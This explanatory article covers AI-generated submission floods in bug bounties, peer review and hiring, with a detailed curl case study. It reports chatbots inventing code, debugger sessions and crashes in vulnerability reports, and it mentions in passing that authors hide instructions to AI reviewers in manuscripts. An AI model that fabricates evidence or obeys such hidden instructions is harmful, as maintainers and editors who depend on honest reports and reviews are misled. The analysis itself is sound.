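# AI-generated submission floods in bug bounties, peer review and hiring

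## How a gatekeeper's workload depends on the cost of submitting

A gatekeeper is the person or body that judges submissions and decides which of them earn a reward, a publication or a job. A submission flood is a rise in submissions beyond what gatekeepers can handle. Software projects, scientific journals and conferences, and employers have all faced floods since large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, made it possible to write a plausible bug report, research paper or cover letter in minutes. Many of these organisations now use AI to sort submissions.

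A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Google and Meta run their own. Most software vendors instead hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, as Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) explain in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. The platform collects and checks the reports, settles disputes and handles payments. The vendor chooses which products are in scope and how much to pay for a flaw, while the platform decides who may submit.

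Peer review offers no cash prize, but a publication can make a researcher's career. Researchers send a paper to a journal or conference, and other researchers read it, usually for free. At a conference, an area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends a decision on each. Organisers can also reject a paper before reviewers have judged its merit, which academics call desk rejection. In hiring, an employer advertises a post, reads the applications and interviews a few people without knowing how productive any of them will be. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket.

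In all three settings, almost anyone may submit, a success is worth far more than the effort of one attempt, and the gatekeeper has to read everything, including the failures. The programmer Bram Cohen complains in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that whoever offers the reward does all the work of checking bogus reports. Charging submitters for that work is an old idea, but Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags noted in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016) that nobody had put it into practice, because it would keep many hackers from submitting at all.

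### The cost of one valid submission

The validity rate is the share of submissions that prove to be what they claim, such as real vulnerabilities among vulnerability reports. (For papers and job applications "valid" is a looser word, and people argue about it.) Suppose that N submissions arrive, that each takes c hours to assess, and that a share v of them is valid. The gatekeeper spends cN hours and ends up with vN valid submissions, so each valid one costs

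cN / vN = c / v hours.

If each assessment takes one hour, a gatekeeper spends 6.7 hours per valid report when 15% of reports are valid, and 20 hours when 5% are. The validity rate at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, fell by roughly this much between 2024 and the middle of 2025. One hour is also a low estimate. In *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of labour in total.

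Laszka and colleagues' model adds monetary values to this. A valid report is worth V to the firm, the bounty is b, and processing any report costs C. Processing therefore costs C/v per valid report, where v is the validity rate, and the programme pays for itself only while v stays above C/(V − b). If a flaw is worth $2,000 to the firm, the bounty is $500 and each report takes $100 of staff time, v must stay above 6.7%. At a validity rate of 15% the firm gains about $830 on each valid report, and at 5% it loses $500, although the valid reports are as good as before.

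The simple formula assumes that every assessment takes equally long. In practice a gatekeeper can throw out obvious rubbish quickly, and that is the purpose of triage, the first sorting of submissions into those worth a full examination and those to reject. If a valid submission takes c hours and an invalid one takes d hours to dismiss, the cost per valid submission is c + d(1 − v)/v. With c at one hour, the time it takes to dismiss a bad submission matters enormously:

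| Validity rate | Hours per valid submission if a bad one takes 1 hour to dismiss | Hours per valid submission if a bad one takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 100.0 | 10.9 |

A gatekeeper who can triage quickly can cope when only 5% of submissions are valid. AI-written submissions can therefore add work even if the share of valid ones stays the same, because a fluent bad report takes longer to dismiss than a clumsy one.

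Triage also introduces errors. A test's false-positive rate is the share of innocent items it wrongly flags, and it matters most when there are many innocent items. A filter with a 1% rate will reject 100 of 10,000 honest applicants. (Security staff also use "false positive" for a reported flaw that does not exist, which is a different mistake.) *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions, a false-positive rate of 62.5%. The sample is tiny, but referees who flag sound work almost as often as flawed work filter poorly.

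### Low validity rates before language models

None of this arithmetic depends on AI. Email spam is the oldest case most people know. One more message costs the sender almost nothing, and the recipients and their mail providers have to do the sorting. Bug bounties had the same problem from early on. In 2013 Facebook received 14,763 reports, more than three times as many as the year before, and a security engineer looked at each one. According to The Next Web's *Facebook paid 330 security researchers $1.5M in 2013* (2014), 687 of them, or 4.65%, were valid. By 2021 the company, now called Meta, was receiving around 25,000 reports a year and paying for just over 800, by its own figures (Meta, 2021). That is about 3%, which understates the share of reports that described real flaws, because bounty programmes generally pay only the first person to report a given flaw. *Incentives and Outcomes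 in Bug Bounties* (2025) records that most reports to Google also lead to no product bug.

Bug bounty platforms did somewhat better. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. HackerOne's figure fell from 54% to around 25% after it let customers limit how often hackers could submit and shut out those with poor records.

Laszka and colleagues explain why hackers sent so many invalid reports. In their model, a hacker earns a bounty for each valid report and loses only the time spent. Checking findings before sending them takes time without producing more valid reports, because the hacker can send everything and let the firm find out which findings are real. The hacker therefore does best by not checking at all. In practice, some hackers forwarded the raw output of automated scanners.

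Facebook's 2013 programme was already at the bad end of the table above, and it survived. Unlike a volunteer project, it had engineers to spare. The supply of bad reports was also limited because a person had to write each one.

### Why effort is informative only when weak candidates find it dearer

A costly signal indicates quality to a gatekeeper because weak submitters find it too expensive to produce. The idea comes from Spence's "Job Market Signaling". However high the cost, the signal must cost able people less than it costs others. Otherwise everyone will respond to the reward in the same way, and the employer will learn nothing.

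In Spence's example, a weaker worker is worth 1 to the employer and a stronger worker is worth 2. An amount y of education costs the weaker worker y and the stronger worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money, and makes neither more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everybody else. If y* is 1.5, a weaker worker who gets that much education nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get with none, so they get none. A stronger worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and gets the education. Any y* between 1 and 2 has the same effect.

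If a machine did nine tenths of the work for everyone, an extension that is not in Spence, the costs would fall to y/10 and y/20. With the bar still at 1.5, a weaker worker would net 1.85 by clearing it, so everyone would clear it and the employer could not tell the groups apart. A bar between 10 and 20 would separate them again. But if the machine helped weaker workers more, so that the cost was y/2 for both groups, no bar would separate them. Weaker workers would stay out only if the bar were above 2, and stronger workers would clear it only if it were below 2.

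The same reasoning applies to a tailored cover letter, a carefully written paper or a detailed bug report. Cohen gives a good informal version of it for bug bounties. Until recently, thinking up a possible attack took more work than checking one, and answering the firm's follow-up questions was a burden. A report with a 1% chance of being right was rarely worth writing then, but now it is worth submitting.

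Raising the bar also adds work for the gatekeeper, because somebody must read whatever submitters produce to clear it. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models this problem in peer review. The editor cannot see quality directly and separates strong researchers from weak ones partly by demanding more ambitious papers. As papers become easier to produce, the editor has to keep demanding more, and reviewers have to check the extra material. Eventually, separating the two groups would take more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. Past some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible choices. This harm does not occur in the version of the model where the editor can see quality directly.

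Authors may also lengthen their submissions without any push from editors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that an applicant's time used to limit both the number and the complexity of submissions, so a cap on the number alone lets applicants with AI pack more into each one. It predicts this will happen almost at once for patents, manuscripts and legal briefs, and more slowly where part of the work happens in the physical world, as in clinical trials.

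There is some direct evidence that signals have weakened. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study in which screening accuracy dropped by 4 to 9% when applicants had access to ChatGPT. In science, Kusumegi and colleagues, whom Achim cites, found that more sophisticated writing went with better odds of publication among manuscripts written by people. Among those written with AI help, it went with worse odds, so an editor who still trusts good prose would favour the wrong papers.

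### Three kinds of flood

A flood of AI-generated submissions can consist of fabricated submissions, plausible but weak ones, or more good ones than anyone can act on. These problems have different remedies, but gatekeepers often talk about "AI submissions" as if they were one problem.

A fabricated submission describes something that does not exist. The slides of Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) analyze a report in which the faulty function, the debugging session and the crash were all invented. Maintainers call this AI slop. The academic equivalent is a paper about an experiment that nobody ran. Such submissions lower the validity rate, but a determined checker can expose them, and much of the checking is mechanical, such as looking for the function in the code.

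Plausible but weak submissions are harder to filter out than flawed ones, since everything in them may be true. Bichler and Gopal treat them as a separate stream for this reason. They describe an experiment in which 35 laboratories run by people used 936 AI agents for twelve weeks, and the agents produced an average of one study each. In a blind comparison with recent preprints by human researchers, the agents' papers were judged better on experimental rigour but worse on novelty and significance. A tool that checks correctness would let most such papers through. In Bichler and Gopal's model, the value of a tool that sorts by significance, relative to one that checks validity, is roughly the ratio of marginal papers to flawed ones, so a journal needs to know the mix of its submissions before it decides which tool to buy. The equivalent in bug bounties is a report of a real bug that has no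 consequences for security.

Good submissions can overwhelm a gatekeeper too, and in that case the hours spent per valid submission are a misleading measure of workload. Suppose a volunteer team has fifteen hours a week, each report takes one hour to review, and 15% of reports are valid. The team can handle ten reports a week but falls far behind at forty, although both volumes take 6.7 hours per valid report. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported that most of the reports reaching curl had become very good even as their number climbed. People from more than two dozen other open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told him they saw the same trend, though this was an informal poll of people who happened to answer. Good reports also take longer to review, hours to days each by Stenberg's later estimate, so the time per report (c) rises along with the number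 of reports (N). Maintainers cannot simply discard the surplus, because an attacker with the same tools can find the same flaws.

Submitters can help in that situation by doing more of the work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects before the maintainers saw any of them.

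### What AI changed for submitters and for judges

In an example Stenberg quotes from the security company Contrast Security, an AI scan of a program of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The company sells security tools and so has a reason to pick a dramatic case, but even a tenth of that ratio would overwhelm a gatekeeper who must accept reports from strangers.

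The change in publishing is slower but large. According to figures collected by Achim, submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) attributes the increase largely to manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text. Editors were much more likely to desk reject these manuscripts, so triage worked, but it took more of the editors' time.

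The number of reviewers has not kept pace with submissions. On one large submission system, review invitations more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024 (Achim). This suggests that journals on that system were sending twice as many requests to get about the same number of reviews.

AI can review submissions as well as write them, and some conferences already use it for official reviews. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records on AI's use in writing and reviewing papers. They conclude that trustworthy evaluation is now the limiting factor. They say AI can produce papers and reviews quickly, but checking evidence, judging novelty and taking responsibility for a decision still take a lot of work. An AI reviewer is also easier to game than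 a panel of strangers, because an author can repeatedly consult a similar model and revise until the verdict improves. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Wang and colleagues consider the evidence for this kind of manipulation strong, but the evidence on how authors adapt once a conference changes its rules much weaker.

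## curl: from fabricated vulnerability reports to accurate ones in greater number

curl, the data-transfer tool that Stenberg leads, has up to 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers, by an estimate that he gave in February 2026 at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. Brockmeier (2026) reported the talk in *Open source security in spite of AI*. No company owns the project. Stenberg works on it full time, but the other six people on its security team in 2025 did not, and Stenberg has said that some of them might have only three hours a week for curl.

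The project publishes most of the reports it receives once it has dealt with them, and Stenberg writes about them on his blog and in an email newsletter, *Daniel's week*. Readers can therefore easily follow the case almost week by week, though nearly every figure is Stenberg's own count.

### The bounty and its record

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, through HackerOne. A low-severity flaw earned $500 and a critical one up to $10,000. For several years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that has since paused its own programme. By the end, reporters had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. That is about $1,150 each.

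Worthless reports arrived from the start and did little harm. Of the 415 reports that curl had received by January 2024, 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds described neither. Typically, someone had searched the source code for a suspicious pattern, or run a simple scanner, and sent in the result hoping for a reward. The maintainers could usually see this at once, so a bad report took them a few minutes to deal with.

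### Anatomy of a fabricated report

On December 28, 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allocated memory. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes, could not find the overflow and asked where it was. The user's answers described code that did not exist, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. A few months earlier, another reporter had mentioned using Bard, then Google's chatbot, and Stenberg had spent very little time on that report.

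The best-known fabricated report came in May 2025. It described an exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, and included a proof of concept, a description of the test machine and output from GDB, a debugger that shows what a program is doing when it crashes. Brockmeier writes that the function in the report and the debugger session were both made up, and that Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience he had wasted far too much time on them. Before chatbots, a debugger log was fair evidence that a reporter had run the program, because forging a convincing one took nearly as much knowledge as producing a real one.

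Stenberg listed some signs of machine writing in the talk: excessive politeness, flawless English, headings in title case, bullet points in threes and great length. When a maintainer asks a question, the reporter apologises and makes a new mistake, because the reporter is only passing messages to a chatbot. These signs are a poor reason to reject a report, because some people with real findings use AI to translate or tidy their English, and Stenberg has had no objection to that.

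By early July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. The remaining three quarters or so were invalid but not obviously slop. Deleting all the recognisable slop would therefore have raised the share of valid reports only from about 5% to about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, and that they had hidden their use of it better.

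Volume was also rising, from about two reports a week in the first half of 2025 to three or four by September. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that someone on the team answered each report within an hour on average, and that several members then examined the claim, which took hours to days. If it seemed to have merit, they questioned the reporter and ran any code supplied. A maintainer with three hours a week could spend all of them on one false report.

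### Declarations, bans and public shaming

In May 2025 Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood what they had submitted. He also began immediately banning people who sent slop, and said he would charge them for the wasted time if he could. According to the announcement, which OSnews reproduced, curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI help.

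The question about AI use worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used it (Brockmeier). It discouraged honesty, because reporters who ticked the box faced extra questions and those who falsely left it blank faced none.

Bans had a similar weakness. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, which matters to users who have built one up, but a newcomer can just open another account. A project can require a minimum reputation, as Node.js has done, but that turns away newcomers with real findings as well. Stenberg also found that there seemed to be a thousand more reporters behind each one he banned.

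He then published the fabricated reports and ridiculed the people who sent them. By his account, this had some effect but did not stop the submissions. Shame and bans work on people who know they are bluffing, but Stenberg thought that many of these reporters, who had asked a chatbot for a security flaw and submitted its answer, sincerely believed they were helping.

### Ending the rewards instead of charging a fee

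At the start of one week in January 2026, curl received seven reports in sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability, and sorting them out took a good while. They brought the year's total to twenty, Stenberg said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). The bug bounty programme stopped at the end of the month.

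In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg blamed slop, a decline in the quality of human-written reports, and a growing number of reporters who would argue at length for a finding but not help to fix it. He also said that the share of valid reports, which fell from above 15% to below 5%, might have dropped because people had already found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years.

HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties. Over the four quarters in which curl's report volume rose sharply, programmes such as Ruby, Node and Rails stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of the cause, but since those projects paid too, money alone cannot explain why curl was hit so much harder. He left the question open. One possible factor is that curl is written in C, where memory errors are a well-known risk and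 so easy for a chatbot to allege. Just over half of the 21 fabricated reports on the list Stenberg published in July 2025 were about overflows, leaks and other memory errors. This explanation is a guess, and curl's fame could matter as much.

Many people urged him to charge for submissions instead and to refund the fee if the report proved real. The idea has some logic. Suppose a reporter believes that a finding has a probability p of being valid, the bounty is b, and an invalid report forfeits a deposit D. Submitting pays only if

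pb > (1 − p)D.

A deposit of just over $5 is enough to deter someone whose finding has a 1% chance of earning a $500 bounty. A researcher with a 50% chance would submit at any deposit below $500. But slop reporters tended to label everything critical, and if they hoped for $10,000, the deposit would have to exceed $101 to deter them at the same 1% chance. The p in the formula is the reporter's own estimate, so someone who trusts a chatbot and is 90% sure of a nonexistent flaw will put down $100, at least the first time.

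Stenberg's objections to a fee were mostly practical. Neither curl nor HackerOne had any means of collecting one. Taking small payments from many countries is complicated, and charge-backs and complaints would make more work for the people the fee was meant to protect. He also thought a fee was a hostile way for an open project to treat the public, and expected it to keep out some people with real findings. Dropping the bounty has that last drawback too, as he had conceded in July 2025 when he wrote that curl might lose some professional researchers, but it needs no bookkeeping. He did not rule out charging a fee in the future.

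curl already had an automated filter for proposed code changes, called pull requests. About 200 jobs build and test each one, and nobody on the team needs to look at it until they pass. A written claim that some code is unsafe cannot be tested this way unless the reporter supplies something to run.

### The return to HackerOne

curl also left HackerOne when the rewards stopped, and asked people to report through GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg's early impressions were mixed. On February 4 he wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. By *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026, the number of reports had gone down, but some slop had already reached the new inbox. In less than a month GitHub brought in only eight reports, of which one was a real vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* of February 27, 2026.

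GitHub's reporting system did not suit the team because it emailed them whole reports, which risked leaking unfixed flaws, and did not let them publish invalid reports or label the slop. curl moved back to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. New reports came in immediately, and Stenberg felt that reporters had been waiting for the old inbox to open.

Stenberg was cautious at first, writing in *Daniel's week* of March 13, 2026 that no reporter had asked about the missing reward and that slop "may" have become less frequent. A week later, obvious slop was still below its old level (*Daniel's week* of March 20, 2026). In late April he said that slop was no longer a problem and that confirmed vulnerabilities were back to 15 or 16% of reports, at least as high a share as in 2024.

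| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | under 2 | 15% | yes |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 | 5% | yes |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 | below 5% for the year | yes |
| February 2026, on GitHub | about 2 | 1 of 8 | no |
| April 2026, on HackerOne | 7 to 8 | 15 to 16% | no |

Reports kept arriving more often. In April 2026 one came every 20 hours on average, according to *Daniel's week* of April 18, and by late May there was more than one a day. Almost every reporter was now using AI. The maintainers could tell from the reports' length and wording, and from the detailed duplicates that arrived when several people ran similar tools on the same code.

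### Six times as many flaws to fix

At 3.5 reports a week, the midpoint for September 2025, and a validity rate of 5%, curl would have about nine confirmed vulnerabilities a year. At seven reports a week and a validity rate of 15.5%, it would have about 56. That is about six times as many flaws to fix from twice as many reports.

The rise in accurate reports shows in the number of CVEs, or entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, that curl publishes. The project issues its own CVEs, and in June 2026 it expected to have published more by the end of the month than in 2023 to 2025 combined (*Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026). The June release alone contained a record 18 (*Daniel's week* of June 26, 2026). The total for the year had reached 45 by mid-September (*Daniel's week* of September 18, 2026), and 24 more followed in October (*Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026).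 Reports came even faster in the autumn, and with the 19 CVEs awaiting publication in early December, 2026 should end with about 88.

The curl maintainers spent far fewer hours per valid report in April 2026 than a year earlier, but they had twice as many reports to assess, and good ones take longer. They also have to work out when each confirmed flaw entered the code, agree on its severity, and write a patch and an advisory for users. Stenberg says the fix itself is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw.

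About 43% of the reports in 2026 described what the team calls "just a bug", which is not a vulnerability but still needs fixing. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly six in ten reports identified a problem to fix, compared with about one in three before 2024.

In *Daniel's week* of June 5, 2026, Stenberg described apologising to curl's contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. He asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers, but he had little hope that they would.

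He had earlier expected the wave to pass. Static code analysers (about fifteen years ago) and fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random input until it fails (about ten years ago), had each turned up many old bugs at first and then few more. In mid-March he wrote that three of the main AI analysis tools seemed to have reported most of what they could find in the existing code. This proved premature for one of them, made by the security company Aisle. Aisle accounted for most of a long queue of reports in early September (*Daniel's week* of September 5, 2026) and reported 160 more bugs later that month.

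Stenberg uses the age of the flaws to judge whether the surge of reports is nearing its end. If the tools had found most of the old mistakes, new reports would typically describe recently introduced ones. In late June the median age of curl's vulnerabilities when reported was still over six years, and one of the 18 in that month's release had been in the code since March 2001.

### A month without reports

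The project did not accept vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the team would close the HackerOne form from July 1 to August 3 and ignore reports sent by email. The team delayed the next release by two weeks to deal with the backlog.

The closure caused fewer problems than one might expect. curl's authority to issue CVEs requires it to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, and Stenberg had accepted that somebody else might have to step in, but nobody needed to. Ordinary bug reports and pull requests accumulated and then returned to normal levels. No company bought a support contract to get around the closure, so Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, though they may equally have given it little thought. He wrote in *What the bliss taught us*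 (2026) that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained an advantage, but that he would be surprised if they had.

The first report arrived 30 minutes after the form reopened. At the pace of early summer, more than thirty reports might have been saved up by then, but only seven came in the first week, and one of them was valid (Stenberg, 2026). So most of the reports expected from July were either never written or not sent to curl right away. A general summer lull is unlikely to explain this, because Stenberg saw little slowdown on the other projects' security teams he belonged to. The relief was temporary, and by mid-September curl had 20 vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

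One of them was a serious use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released, reported by a researcher at Anthropic. Under unlikely conditions, a malicious server could have exploited it to run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg (2026) noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl, which grades severity as LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL, had published only two HIGH vulnerabilities since 2021. The team shortened its release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out. The report was AI-assisted, so a project that ignored such reports would have missed the vulnerability.

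### Handling minor flaws in public

About ten reports a day arrived over a weekend in mid-October and the days after it, and Stenberg spent most of a week sorting them (*Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026). In response, the team changed who handles reports. From October 26 it asked people to file anything below HIGH severity as a public issue on GitHub and to send only suspected HIGH and CRITICAL flaws to HackerOne, where they would stay private.

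Stenberg (2026) explained the reasoning in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He acknowledged that each report would take no less work, but more people could share it. Researchers with AI tools searched for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fix as soon as curl announced a set of fixes, and he wanted them to do that before the release. Linux distributions, which package curl for their users, could also follow the fixes earlier.

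Users bear some of the risk, because attackers may be able to read about a flaw on GitHub weeks before the release that fixes it. Stenberg accepted this only for minor flaws. He thought researchers were unlikely to file a serious flaw publicly by mistake, since they almost never understate their findings. More than 90% of submissions over the previous few years had quickly proved to be below HIGH severity.

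The curl team can't just throw away LOW reports, because the CVE system has an appeals process through which somebody else can issue an entry for a real vulnerability that curl refuses. One reporter had already appealed after curl declined to treat a bug as a vulnerability, and the appeal ended in curl's favour in June 2026. The team can, however, reject more borderline reports. AI tools were combining curl's hundreds of options in sequences that no application would use and flagging each odd result as a vulnerability. Stenberg wanted to reject more of those on the grounds that they harm nobody.

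He was less patient with people who told him to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months and that every one had involved AI. Fabrications had been practically gone since the spring, though the sender of one in August was banned. Ignoring the rest would leave known flaws in place. The reports also now tended to include a working reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. He still complained that reports ran to hundreds of lines and repeated themselves, and that reporters let the AI write for them. curl now asks people, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

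Under the new system, a maintainer first labels each report for assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then changes the label to LOW, MEDIUM or NONE (an ordinary bug), and will reconsider if someone objects with a convincing argument (Stenberg 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). At about the same time, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests. AI-assisted changes had been multiplying, some from people who did not seem to understand what they were submitting, so automated tests alone were no longer enough.

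### Forty-five findings in one email

After Anthropic reported the serious flaw, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which the company scans important open-source projects for security problems. On November 5 an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities in curl, one rated MEDIUM and 44 LOW. Stenberg (2026) published the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
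|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong one treated curl's correct behaviour as the flaw and recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings in this batch, 41 identified something that needed fixing, a far better rate than ordinary reports achieved. The email called them all vulnerabilities, but only 11% were. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought the word was used much too readily. The 11% is not quite comparable with the 15 or 16% of the spring, because the team had since raised its threshold for a LOW severity rating, which lowers the validity rate for the same submissions.

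The label matters because maintainers handle vulnerability claims first. Aisle reported 160 bugs in September, many with patches, and said they were not vulnerabilities, so the maintainers worked through them in whatever order they liked, with no deadline (*Daniel's week* of September 25, 2026). By contrast, the team worked hard for days on the scanner's findings. Stenberg entered them on GitHub, partly by script and partly by hand, and spread them out to spare his colleagues. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven bugs from the batch remained unfixed on November 18. Many were problems that no user had ever run into, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

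A second batch of 25 findings, all rated LOW, arrived in the first week of December. The team postponed work on it until after the December 9 release, according to *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026. It had 19 vulnerabilities to publish in that release and was adapting 43 patches for three older versions of curl that it maintains for paying customers. Stenberg could no longer say exactly how many reports were coming in, because they are harder to count on GitHub than they were on HackerOne. AI was also bringing help. More people had contributed code to curl in 2026 than in any previous year, many for the first time, though their work also has to be reviewed.

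### Why the reports improved

Fabricated reports were a daily nuisance in January 2026 but rare by April. In between, curl stopped paying bounties, changed platform twice and received reports from people with better AI tools.

The move to GitHub can explain why curl received few reports in February, since they picked up again as soon as HackerOne reopened. It does little to explain why the later reports were better, because they came through HackerOne, as the slop had. The month away may have deterred some habitual senders of slop, but Stenberg's figures don't show whether it did.

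The argument that money drives slop is that a chatbot's guess is worth sending for a small chance of $10,000 but hardly worth sending for nothing. Slop did decline after the rewards stopped. Yet curl still received some on GitHub in the first fortnight, when there was no prospect of payment, and the total volume of reports later rose far above its level under the bounty. At FOSDEM, one developer asked Stenberg what to do about a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty (Brockmeier).

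Better tools are the best-supported explanation, at least for the rise in good reports, because that rise began while curl was still paying for reports. By mid-October 2025, AI-assisted findings had already contributed a great deal to the more than 300 bugs that curl had fixed in a single release cycle (*Daniel's week* of October 17, 2025). In one week that December, all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had been found with AI assistance, though two of the week's six reports were still slop (*Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025). Many other projects told Stenberg in April that they were seeing the same surge, which curl's decision about its own rewards cannot explain. Better tools could also have reduced slop directly, if a careless person who asks an AI for a vulnerability now gets a real bug instead of an invented one.

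The disappearance of slop still has two plausible causes, the end of bounty payments and better tools, and both changes happened at curl within about two months. A programme that kept paying through the spring of 2026 would be a better test.

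## Paid bug bounties: proof requirements, reputation scores and closed programmes

Many programmes kept paying for reports through the spring of 2026. The broadest figures come from HackerOne, whose customers received 46,947 reports in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. The company's chief technology officer, Rice (2026), writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that about a quarter of these reports described valid, exploitable flaws, the same share as before the surge.

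If rewards alone led AI users to send slop, the share of valid reports should have collapsed, as it did at curl in 2025. It held steady, but the larger total still created a lot of extra work. Valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700 a month, and other reports from about 20,000 to 35,200. At six minutes each, dismissing the additional 15,200 would take about 1,500 hours a month. HackerOne also has an interest in these numbers. It used them in April to launch a product that checks reports (HackerOne, 2026), and a stable validity rate reassures customers that outsiders' findings are still worth paying for.

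Report volume at HackerOne kept climbing, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 130% higher than a year earlier, according to the company's *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage, calls January 2026 the end of a "human-only" era. That can't be right, since curl had received fabricated reports through HackerOne long before. Wordfence, which pays for flaws in the website software WordPress, was also receiving reports involving AI before then. It began asking reporters about AI in late November 2025. In the first full week 16% of reports involved AI, and by the following spring about 66% did (*The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*, Wordfence, 2026).

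Bugcrowd's figures are more alarming and harder to interpret. In a post of March 10, 2026, Bugcrowd wrote that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, excluding legitimate reports produced in the traditional way. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* described this as a more than fourfold rise in submissions. But a queue consists of reports still waiting, and it can quadruple with a much smaller rise in submissions. Suppose a platform receives and clears 1,000 reports a week and has 1,000 waiting. If arrivals double and staffing stays the same, 4,000 will be waiting three weeks later. In this example, slightly more than a doubling would produce Bugcrowd's figure, and Lee reports a surge of that size across the industry from February. Bugcrowd also sells triage, and was using the number to justify new restrictions.

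### Signal scores and the Node.js threshold

HackerOne's established defence against careless reporters is a score called Signal. When a customer closes a report, HackerOne adds or subtracts reputation points depending on the verdict, and Signal is the reporter's average per report. It ranges from −10, if all their reports were spam, to 7, if all led to a fix. According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, reporters have no score until customers have closed more than three of their reports. Duplicates, withdrawn reports and reports the customer marked "informative" (accurate but needing no action) do not affect the score.

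A customer can set a minimum Signal, which HackerOne works out from the previous 365 days. The usual minimum is 0. At 1.0, which HackerOne used to call "Strict", only people with a demonstrable record of success can submit freely, according to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*. If a share v of someone's reports led to fixes and the rest were spam, their Signal is

7v − 10(1 − v),

which reaches 1.0 when v is about 65%. Milder rejections cost fewer points, so in practice the bar is somewhat lower. And because informative reports do not count, someone with four real flaws and forty harmless observations has a perfect 7. Signal punishes fabrication but does little about reports that are true and trivial.

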